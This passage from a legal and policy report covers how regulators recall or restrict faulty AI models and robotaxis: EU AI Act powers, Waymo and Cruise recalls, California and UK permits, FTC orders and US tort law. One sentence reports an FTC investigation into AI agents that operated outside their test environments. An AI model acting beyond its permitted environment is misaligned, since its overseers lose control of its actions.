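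Although the measure is worded as a request, under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The fine is a strong incentive to comply, but the Commission cannot itself switch off the model.

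#### What recalling a model would mean

The definitions of recall and withdrawal mention only AI systems, but a court would probably adapt them to models. Recalling a model would then mean taking it out of service, or disabling its use, for those who already have access, and withdrawing it would mean stopping further supply. A provider could argue that recalling a model has no legal meaning, but this argument is weak because it would make part of Article 93 pointless.

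Withdrawal and recall should have much the same effect on a model that runs on its provider's own servers. But a provider might read "withdraw" as an instruction to stop accepting new customers and let existing ones finish their contracts. If the Commission wanted to move customers off a faulty version they had pinned, requesting a recall would be safer.

Copies of the model on other companies' clouds are harder to reach, because Article 93 lets the Commission make requests only to providers. Amazon does not become the provider of another company's model just by hosting it. The model's provider would have to use whatever rights its contract with Amazon gave it, and the same applies to versions that customers have fine-tuned. An airworthiness directive, by contrast, binds whoever operates the aircraft. If the provider has published the weights, it cannot disable the copies that people have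 downloaded. It could only stop offering the file and ask people to delete their copies.

The Commission can often act against an AI system instead of the model it runs on. Since the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has been the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. It has the powers of a national authority over them, including the power to order a recall or an alert to end users. The Office could therefore act against a chatbot that runs on its provider's own model, as a system, without settling what it means to recall a model. It would still need to find a breach of a duty that already applies.

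The Office can also order the company to keep data needed to assess compliance, which might preserve records of past answers that the company would otherwise delete. If a company ignores an order, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, so after eight months the penalties could exceed the largest fine for refusing to recall a model.

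The European Union requires the Office to publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments in these cases, and to name the companies. Article 93 does not require this for models. A structured dialogue could therefore end with a provider repairing a dangerous fault that its customers never learn about.

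## Robotaxi recalls and operating permits, 2022 to 2026

Companies have filed recalls for driverless cars since 2022, so these vehicles show how recall law works when nobody has bought the product. NHTSA treats an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the car, as motor vehicle equipment, so its maker must report a safety defect even if it never sells the system. In some places robotaxi companies also need a permit, and the authority that grants it can restrict a fleet without waiting for a recall.

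### The first driverless recalls

In October 2021, a driverless test car run by Pony.ai hit a traffic sign on a road divider in Fremont, California. NHTSA told the company it considered the software defective, and Pony.ai agreed to a recall in March 2022. The recall covered only three cars, which the company had already repaired, but it established that driving software can be subject to recall on its own.

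In 2022 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled the software in 80 cars after one of them turned left across the path of an oncoming car in San Francisco and two people were injured. Cruise updated the software in July and filed the recall weeks later, which confirmed that a company must report a defect even if it has already repaired it. In April 2023, it recalled 300 cars after one ran into the back of a city bus. Its third recall, of 950 cars in November 2023, concerned what a car does after a collision. An ordinary car cannot have this defect because the driver makes that decision.

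Waymo filed its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. The cars hit it because their software misjudged how the pickup would move while a tow truck pulled it at an angle. The case shows why a fault in one robotaxi usually counts as a fault in the whole fleet.

### A recall with no outside owners

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains Waymo's entries on the agency's standard form, which is designed for cars owned by someone other than the company filing it.

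| Line of the form | Waymo's entry | What remains of the recall step |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Its 5th and 6th generation driving systems, "produced" from 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026 | Remains, but the last date is when Waymo changed where the cars could drive |
| Number affected | 3,791, all with the defect | Remains, and is exact because Waymo owns the cars |
| Defect | On faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane | Remains |
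| Cause | Blank | Missing |
| Purchasers | Blank | Falls away |
| Chronology | Incident and restriction on 20 April, decision to recall on 24 April | Remains |
| Remedy | For now, keep cars away from faster roads that are likely to flood | Remains, with the final remedy still to come |
| Reimbursement | Blank | Falls away, since no outside owner could have paid for a repair |
| Notices | "No Owners" and "No Dealers" | Fall away |

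Waymo wrote that it owned all the affected vehicles, so there was "no need for notifications" under the rules on recall letters. This is a reasonable reading, since the rules require letters only to owners, dealers and distributors. The recall is then mostly a record for the regulator, NHTSA, which also publishes it. Without the filing, the public would have had no official account of the defect.

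Waymo imposed the restriction through weather controls and map changes that reached every car on the day of the incident. But Waymo had not repaired the software, so a car could still slow down and drive into deep water in a place the maps and weather controls did not cover.

NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy. In its reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy and to submit a draft of its owner letter before mailing it, although there were no owners to notify. The reply also requires quarterly progress reports, starting after the quarter "in which notification to purchasers occurs". Such notification never occurs in a company-operated fleet, so NHTSA would do better to count from the date of the defect report.

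### Eight Waymo recalls

The table lists Waymo's recalls by the month in which it reported them.

| Reported | Number | Systems | Fault | Remedy | Fixed before filing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 24E013 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a towed truck | Software | Yes |
| June 2024 | 24E049 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Software and maps | Yes |
| May 2025 | 25E034 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Software | Yes, in December 2024 |
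| December 2025 | 25E084 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Software | Yes, on 17 November |
| May 2026 | 26E026 | 3,791 | Drove into floodwater | Restriction, with final remedy to follow | No, but restricted |
| June 2026 | 26E035 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Restriction, then software | No, but restricted |
| November 2026 | 26E086 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with final remedy to follow | No, but restricted |
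| November 2026 | Filed with 26E086 | 4,488 | Moved off against police hand signals | Software | Yes, on 6 November |

Waymo had finished updating the software before it filed in five of the eight cases, and had already restricted where the cars could drive in the other three. It therefore did not have to persuade anyone to bring in a car.

As with Tesla's software updates, the reporting deadline depends heavily on when the company decides that it has a safety defect. Waymo approved the school-bus repair on 30 October 2025 but did not decide on a recall until 2 December. *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a copy of NHTSA's record of the case, gives 8 December as the date NHTSA received the report, four working days after the decision. NHTSA's posted copy of the report is dated 10 December. The flood report also has two dates, 1 May in NHTSA's reply and 6 May on the posted copy,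 and the earlier one is five working days after that recall decision.

### The school-bus recall

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

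Waymo deployed this release widely in mid-September. On 22 September one of its cars drove around a school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off, and a local television station, WXIA-TV, broadcast a video of it (Wessling, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It cited only this incident but judged that there had probably been others, because the cars were covering about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Updates can spread faults as quickly as repairs, and at that weekly mileage the fleet would have driven 15 million miles or more with this one.

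Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed new software in the cars between 5 and 17 November. Also in November, the Austin school district in Texas (Austin ISD) wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began. Five of these violations came after a letter of 5 November in which, according to the district, Waymo assured it that updates were in place. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

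Some of those five cars may not yet have had the update, since Waymo only began installing it on 5 November. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that Austin officials pointed to at least three incidents after Waymo had finished installing it.

The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request. When it announced the recall on 5 December, it said that the software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes the company's more cautious statement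 that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance".

The flood recall shows that Waymo can restrict its cars by time and place within a day. In Austin, it could have avoided streets with school bus stops for an hour or two each morning and afternoon until somebody had tested the repair. Trips would have been longer, Waymo would have earned less, and some passengers would have taken other cars, whose drivers also pass school buses illegally. But the district asked only for a temporary measure against a fault that Waymo had already confirmed, and the fault put children at risk who had not chosen to ride.

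Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. The comparison helps show whether robotaxis make roads safer overall, but it is a poor test of whether a particular fault is a defect, because this fault was in the software of 3,067 cars, unlike a careless driver's habit, which affects only the car they are driving.

### What happened after the update

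The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. NTSB lists both Waymo and the school district as parties to the investigation, which gives the district a formal role it did not have in the recall. At least one violation involved a mistake by one of the remote operators who advise the cars in unclear situations. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that the operator, in Michigan, misidentified a school bus. A software update to the car might not prevent that kind of mistake.

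On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post that quotes NHTSA's opening document, "a majority" of the incidents the agency identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

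This proves that the behaviour continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced it. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 20 buses in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the 50 weeks after it. Most incidents would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from about 2.2 to 0.6. Summer holidays and the growth of the fleet would also complicate the comparison. NHTSA keeps the totals confidential, so only the agency and Waymo can do this calculation with the real numbers.

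NHTSA has asked for better evidence than a count of incidents. Two days before Waymo announced the recall, the agency sent it *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, NHTSA could calculate how often an encounter led to a violation. The agency also requested video from at least 30 seconds before each violation until 30 seconds after it, the role of any remote operator, and a list of relevant software changes, including those planned for the next 120 days. A carmaker could rarely supply all this about cars it had sold. Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day if it failed to answer.

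Waymo's lack of citations since March is weaker evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the authorities act. Waymo wrote that the first violation it knew of had not led to a citation.

The freeway recalls also test whether an update cures a defect. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day. It decided to issue a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) dates the recall report to 12 June, when Waymo had no remedy beyond the restriction.

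The first posted version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the planned remedy only as "software improvements" and new operating procedures. NHTSA's July version describes the finished remedy. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

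Less than four months later, the cars were driving into closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. Waymo describes the old defect as driving in freeway construction zones and the new one as driving in closed freeway lanes, but the two descriptions overlap heavily. The June update may have prevented many incidents, but it did not make the cars reliable enough for a regulator to keep allowing them on freeways.

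In both cases, the dangerous behaviour continued after every car had the update. A broken steering part has a known cause and a mechanic can check the replacement, but driving software may pass a school bus for several reasons, and fixing one can leave the others.

Wilson also reports that Waymo thinks recall procedures do not reflect how companies continuously improve driving software. The objection has some merit, because a rule that treats each release as the final repair is better suited to parts such as brake pads. But, as with Tesla's Autopilot recall, the June filing stated a remedy that outsiders could use to judge what happened next.

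### Who else had reason to know

Recall letters go to owners because owners can keep a dangerous car off the road. In a robotaxi fleet, the company does this itself, and the other people at risk need different information.

Warnings are least useful to riders. Someone booking a trip in heavy rain might prefer another car if she knew about the flood defect, but the restriction protects her even if she reads nothing. If a company keeps its cars running while it prepares a repair, a short notice in the booking app would cost little and let passengers decide whether to ride. Waymo has an account for each person who books, so it could reach them far more easily than a carmaker can reach the third owner of an old sedan.

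School districts have a stronger case for being notified, because a bus driver who knows that a robotaxi may start moving again can keep children on the kerb until it has gone. Waymo wrote to the Austin district only after the district's buses had recorded many of the violations, and the district understood the letter to mean that the problem was solved. A useful notice would have included the date by which every car would have the new software and a warning to drivers not to rely on a stopped Waymo staying stopped before then.

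Police officers needed to know about the fault behind the other recall of November 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that led to the recall. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. An officer who knew about this fault could have stayed in view or closed the lane with a vehicle. Waymo had repaired the software by the time it filed, so a notice sent with the filing would have come too late to help. The same is true of five of Waymo's eight recalls.

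Road crews face the greatest danger from a car in a closed lane, but the company that closes the lane usually has no relationship with Waymo. The state transport department, which often has to approve lane closures in advance, could pass warnings to that company.

Federal recall law requires none of these notices. California has begun to provide for notices in the other direction, from officials to companies. Under a state law in force since July 2026, emergency officials can tell a robotaxi company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company must direct its cars accordingly within two minutes. The police can also issue the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. These powers help once officials know of a problem, but officials still depend on the company to report faults it finds itself.

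### California's permits

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars on public roads. To charge passengers, it also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV approves where and under what conditions the cars may drive. It approved Waymo's current operating area on 21 November 2025, according to a document Waymo filed with the commission. NHTSA's school-bus investigation had been open for a month by then, so a federal investigation does not automatically hold up a state permit.

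The California DMV can suspend driverless permits with immediate effect, as it did with Cruise's on 24 October 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. It said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the car moved again, which Cruise disputed.

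Cruise filed its recall of 950 cars two weeks later. By then the suspension had taken its driverless cars off California's roads, and Cruise had stopped driverless service in the rest of the country. The recall added a public description of the defect and a repair that Cruise had to complete before its cars returned to the road.

The penalties came later and mostly concerned what Cruise had failed to report. The Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that left out the dragging, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. The total of about $2.1 million was small for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. Losing the permits cost it far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

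Waymo, which had strong reason to avoid Cruise's fate, reported a crash with a child more promptly. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA notes that Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required crash report five days later.

### The 2026 freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The restriction applied to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), from the local news site MyNewsLA. The department cited two incidents. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, a date given in the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles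 that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the California DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV based this finding on "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Nobody had been hurt. The DMV did not have to identify the fault in the software, but NHTSA would have had to establish a safety defect before ordering a recall.

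A permit also lets a regulator match the restriction to the danger. In 2023 the DMV stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars, whereas in 2026 it banned Waymo's from freeways but let them keep driving on city streets. The 2026 order applies only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway trips, three of them outside the state: Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo paused freeway driving in those three voluntarily, as *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) also reports. The federal recall, which Waymo filed on 19 November, covers the whole fleet. If Waymo resumes freeway driving in Phoenix, NHTSA can judge whether the recall remedy is good enough.

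The department was right to count the danger to road workers separately, even though the ban may cause more crashes than it prevents. Waymo claims that its cars are in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, passengers who switch to a human-driven car for a freeway trip may be less safe. But an average over all trips is a poor measure of the risk to a road worker from a car that treats his closed lane as open. He bears the extra danger without getting any of the convenience.

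The ban was quicker than the recall, but the DMV did not announce it until 17 November, six days after it took effect.

Austin had no comparable power in 2025. Texas law prevents cities from regulating self-driving cars, and the state did not require its own authorisation until 2026. The school district could document violations, ask Waymo to stop and complain to federal agencies, but it could not make Waymo change its hours.

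### The UK's licences and redress notices

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 brings approval, operation and penalties into one national system. The government must authorise a vehicle before it may legally drive itself, and a named company is then responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle can travel without anyone ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. One company can hold both roles, as Waymo might, but the duties remain legally separate. That company would answer for faults in the driving software under the first role and for a remote operator's mistakes under the second.

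The government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It can also fine a company or issue a compliance notice requiring it to correct a failure. A redress notice goes further than anything in US recall law, because it can require a company to make good the loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance its failure caused. If a robotaxi blocked a road for an hour after its operator ignored an alert, the notice could in principle require an apology or a payment to the people it delayed, even if they were not customers.

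The Act also makes it a crime to give the authorities false or incomplete information relevant to safety, with heavier penalties if death or serious injury follows. This covers conduct like Cruise's omission in 2023. Before granting a permit for a passenger service, the government must consult the emergency services and road authorities likely to be substantially affected. The consultation puts the company in contact with these bodies but does not guarantee that they will hear about a fault discovered later.

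Authorities have hardly used these powers so far. The UK government planned to allow pilot services from 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The comparison below is therefore between the UK law as written and US rules that authorities have already used.

| | US federal recall | California permit | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A report within five working days of the company's decision, but that decision may take weeks | 22 days after the Cruise crash, and two days after Waymo's last reported closed-lane incidents | Untested |
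| Evidence | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety | A finding that the driving endangers the public | Failure to meet a requirement, or a traffic offence by the car |
| Notice | A public report, with no letters if the company owns the fleet | An announcement, which can come after the order | Consultation before a service starts |
| Compensation | None for harm already done | None | A redress notice can order it |

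Regulators can act faster through permits than through recalls, but recalls leave a better record. A permit authority can stop dangerous driving while engineers are still looking for the cause, though its order need not describe the repair or cover cars in other states. NHTSA can track one defect nationwide for years, and it can demand data whether or not the company wants a permit renewed.

Of the three, only the UK Act offers anything to people who have suffered a loss, and the government decides whether to use it. Injured people in the UK can also claim under a 2018 law, which generally requires the insurer to pay when an insured car causes an injury while driving itself. In California, the woman whom the Cruise car dragged received nothing through the permit suspension or the recall, but she reached a settlement with the company, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

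## US consumer-protection orders and product-liability suits, 2023 to 2026

A company needs no permit to offer a chatbot in the United States, so regulators have none to revoke, as they can with a robotaxi company. Unless a hosted model is part of a car or a medical device, its faults fall mainly under two general bodies of law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and state tort law lets injured people sue for compensation.

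### Section 5 and silence about a fault

Section 5 of the FTC Act covers services as well as goods, so it does not matter whether a chatbot is an "article". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. FTC staff wrote in a post on hosted models that providers must keep their promises to users and business customers wherever they made them, and that the agency can also act against a company for omitting an important fact. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

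Unlike carmakers, which must file Part 573 reports, a provider that finds a fault has no duty under Section 5 to report it to the FTC or notify users by a deadline. But keeping quiet about a known danger can be unfair under Section 5. In *International Harvester* (1984), the manufacturer had known for years that its tractors could spray hot fuel over the driver when someone opened the tank, but had not adequately warned owners. The FTC held that the company's silence was unfair but not deceptive. It issued no order because the company had by then written to owners.

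A provider that fixes a model's dosing errors without telling people who are still following the old advice could be in a similar position. Those people cannot avoid a danger they don't know about, and emailing them would cost the provider little. But the FTC would first have to learn of the fault, and the provider has little reason to notify them quickly. The agency cannot obtain monetary penalties for a first violation of section 5, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*.

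### Who had to be told under four AI orders

The FTC can require notices in an order once it has accused a company of breaking the law. Four companies that provide or use AI agreed to such orders between 2023 and 2025.

| Company | Fault the FTC alleged | Who had to be told | What they were offered | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | False face-recognition matches, 2012 to 2020 | People in a biometric database, or whom the company acted against because of a match | A written reply to complaints | At least three years from the end of use to the proposed order |
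| Evolv | Unproven claims about finding weapons | Some schools that signed contracts from April 2022 to June 2023 | A right to cancel | About 17 to 32 months after signing |
| DoNotPay | Untested claims about a "robot lawyer" | People who subscribed from 2021 to 2023 | Possible refunds from a $193,000 payment | Up to 18 to 54 months after subscribing |
| Workado | An unproven claim of 98 percent accuracy | Subscribers to its AI detector | Nothing beyond the notice | Up to ten months after the proposed order |

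The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, some with people added to the database because of events thousands of miles away. Employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent shoppers. A settlement announced in December 2023 banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to tell people when it enrolled them in a biometric security database and when it acted against them because of the system's output.

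These are the only notices in the four cases that go to the people affected rather than to the AI company's customers. A shopper who learns that a guard stopped her because of a match can dispute the match, whereas the rejected applicants in the earlier recruitment example would have no reason to complain. But Rite Aid has to give notice only when it enrols someone or acts against them, and it closed its last stores in 2025.

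Evolv advertised its scanner, Evolv Express, as using AI to find weapons while ignoring harmless items. The FTC's complaint described a school where the scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. On 5 December 2024, a court entered the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order gave Evolv seven days to email the schools that they could cancel their contracts. If Evolv had no sign within 20 business days that a school had opened the email, it had to send the notice by tracked post. The school then had 60 days to cancel through a one-step online form, and could choose to end the contract at once or at the end of term.

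Any provider with its customers' email addresses could copy this procedure, but the notice itself was much weaker. In the prescribed wording, Evolv told schools only that the FTC considered some of its marketing claims misleading, not that the scanner might miss a knife.

The order also excluded schools from cancelling if they had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. These exclusions make sense if the aim was to release customers who relied on the advertising, since many of the others had already seen how the scanners performed. They would make little sense in a safety warning, because a missed knife is just as dangerous in a school with 15 scanners. Schools that cancelled stopped owing future fees but got no refund. The FTC had sued under a provision that, since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, does not let courts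 order refunds.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to software that drafted legal letters and started small-claims cases. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" worked as well as a human one. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 gave the company 180 days to email subscribers that the FTC considered its claims unproven and that the company had stopped making them. The order did not require the company to advise anyone to get an old letter checked. Someone who had relied on a faulty letter in 2022 might have heard nothing until July 2025, when it could have been too late to repair the case.

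Workado claimed that its detector could tell with 98 percent accuracy whether AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, and an FTC official compared its performance to a coin toss. The email to subscribers that the FTC drafted in its *Decision and Order* (2025) includes neither point. It mentions only a lack of proof, and adds the company's hope that customers will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". The FTC prescribed that sentence, whereas EU rules on recall notices forbid wording that plays down a danger.

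The FTC proposed the Workado order in April 2025 and approved the final version on 28 August, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The proposed version gave the company 180 days from the final order to send the emails, so some subscribers could have waited until February 2026 for a message drafted ten months earlier. If a teacher had used the detector to accuse a student of cheating, only the teacher would get the email.

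In the Evolv, DoNotPay and Workado cases, the FTC objected to the companies' advertising, so the notices mostly correct it. A provider that promised less could have a more dangerous fault without deceiving anyone.

### The FTC's retreat from some AI cases

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its orders and, where appropriate, change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency first did so on 22 December 2025, when it set aside a 2024 order that had banned Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews (Inside Privacy, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*; Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025).

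In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that its original complaint had not shown that anyone had published a false review. It also rejected the view that a tool with legitimate uses is unlawful because someone might misuse it. The reversal has little direct bearing on defect notices because the case concerned misuse by customers. The FTC cited DoNotPay as an example of enforcement that would continue.

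But the reasoning could make it harder to act against a provider that stays silent about a fault, because the FTC would have to show actual or likely injury, and much of the evidence might be in the provider's own logs. The agency has also rescinded a policy that required health apps and smart devices to warn users of breaches of their medical data, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

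In other respects the FTC has tried to expand its role. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes a proposal of 1 July on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Under the proposal, a developer would probably be deceiving users if it steered a model's answers towards aims they did not expect without clearly disclosing this. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the agency did not identify any consumer who had been deceived, and that the US Constitution protects a developer's choices about a model's answers as it protects a newspaper's editing.

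The proposal concerns deliberate steering, so it would not cover an accidental fault. But the FTC's premise that people who buy a helpful assistant expect accurate answers would also support a case against a provider that kept selling a model it knew to be unreliable.

By the autumn of 2026 the FTC was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models, over incidents in which AI agents had operated outside their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan reports the investigation in *A view from DC* and writes that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would consider new powers only if product-liability and consumer-protection law proved insufficient. How much tort law requires of a provider after release therefore matters for federal policy too.

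### Duties to warn and recall after a sale

Tort law varies by state. Many courts consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the rules. It does not bind a court that has not adopted it, and some states reject or narrow the duties it describes.

Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned. A reasonable seller would warn if four conditions are met.

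| Condition | How it might apply to a hosted model |
|---|---|
| The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk to people or property | Dangerous medical advice could qualify, but a purely financial loss would not |
| It can identify people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk | Easy for account holders, hard for anonymous users and affected persons |
| It can reach them with a warning they can act on | An email may work, unless they have already acted on the answer |
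| The risk is great enough to justify the burden | The burden is small if the provider can search past conversations |

Suppose a chatbot gives a woman the wrong dose of a medicine on Monday. The provider finds and fixes the fault that night without disclosing it, and on Friday she takes the dose and falls ill. Section 10 would suit her case well, since the provider knew of the danger four days before the harm and could have emailed her. But she has a claim only because she fell ill, and to win she would have to find out about the fault.

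Section 11, on recalls, is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acts unreasonably after a government directive specifically requires a recall, or after it starts one voluntarily. The Institute left most decisions about recalls to regulators because recalls are expensive and depend on evidence about a whole product line, which a court deciding one person's injury case may not have.

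The rule on voluntary recalls in section 11 could penalise a provider for a partial repair. The rule does not apply if the provider does nothing. But if the provider repairs the default version and carelessly leaves a faulty copy on another company's cloud, someone injured by that copy could argue that the recall was negligent. It is unclear whether a court would treat a repair on a server as a recall.

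Ordinary negligence law could require a provider to stop serving a dangerous model, regardless of section 11. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania case about a diet drug. The court held that a company is negligent if it keeps supplying a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The same reasoning could apply to a hosted model because the provider supplies it anew with every answer.

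### When a chatbot app counts as a product

Sections 10 and 11 of the Restatement apply only to products. Section 19 defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property, but services do not. Because the Restatement covers leases and some free supplies as well as sales, the difficulty for a hosted chatbot is that it is intangible and looks like a service.

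*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known US ruling on this question. Character Technologies runs an app in which users talk to AI versions of fictional and real people. After a 14-year-old user in Florida died by suicide, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the app was defectively designed and that the company failed to warn of its dangers.

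In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the plaintiff's claims. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. A failure to check users' ages, for example, could be a defect in the app. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution.

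The ruling only allowed the case to continue and does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

A wrong answer is harder to classify as a product defect than a missing age check. A provider would cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software might be different if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce. A tool sold for calculating doses fits that description better than a general chatbot, whose provider could argue that its answers are more like the contents of the mushroom guide. The EU dispute over information and software involves much the same distinction.

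Courts have also divided over other software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. A mother had sued after a man released with the help of the algorithm allegedly killed her son. The court reasoned that nobody distributed the algorithm commercially and that it was neither tangible nor similar enough to something tangible.

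In 2023, two California courts disagreed on whether product-liability claims over social media could proceed. A state judge in Los Angeles rejected them but let negligence claims continue. A federal judge examined the alleged defects one by one and allowed some product claims, including those about parental controls and age checks. The court in *Garcia* later reasoned similarly, considering particular features without classifying everything on the service as a product.

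After *Garcia*, a New York appeals court dismissed product-liability claims against social media companies in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), which arose from a mass shooting in Buffalo. The court relied mainly on section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for other people's posts. The ruling may not help chatbot providers much, because their own models write the answers.

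### Product defects or negligence
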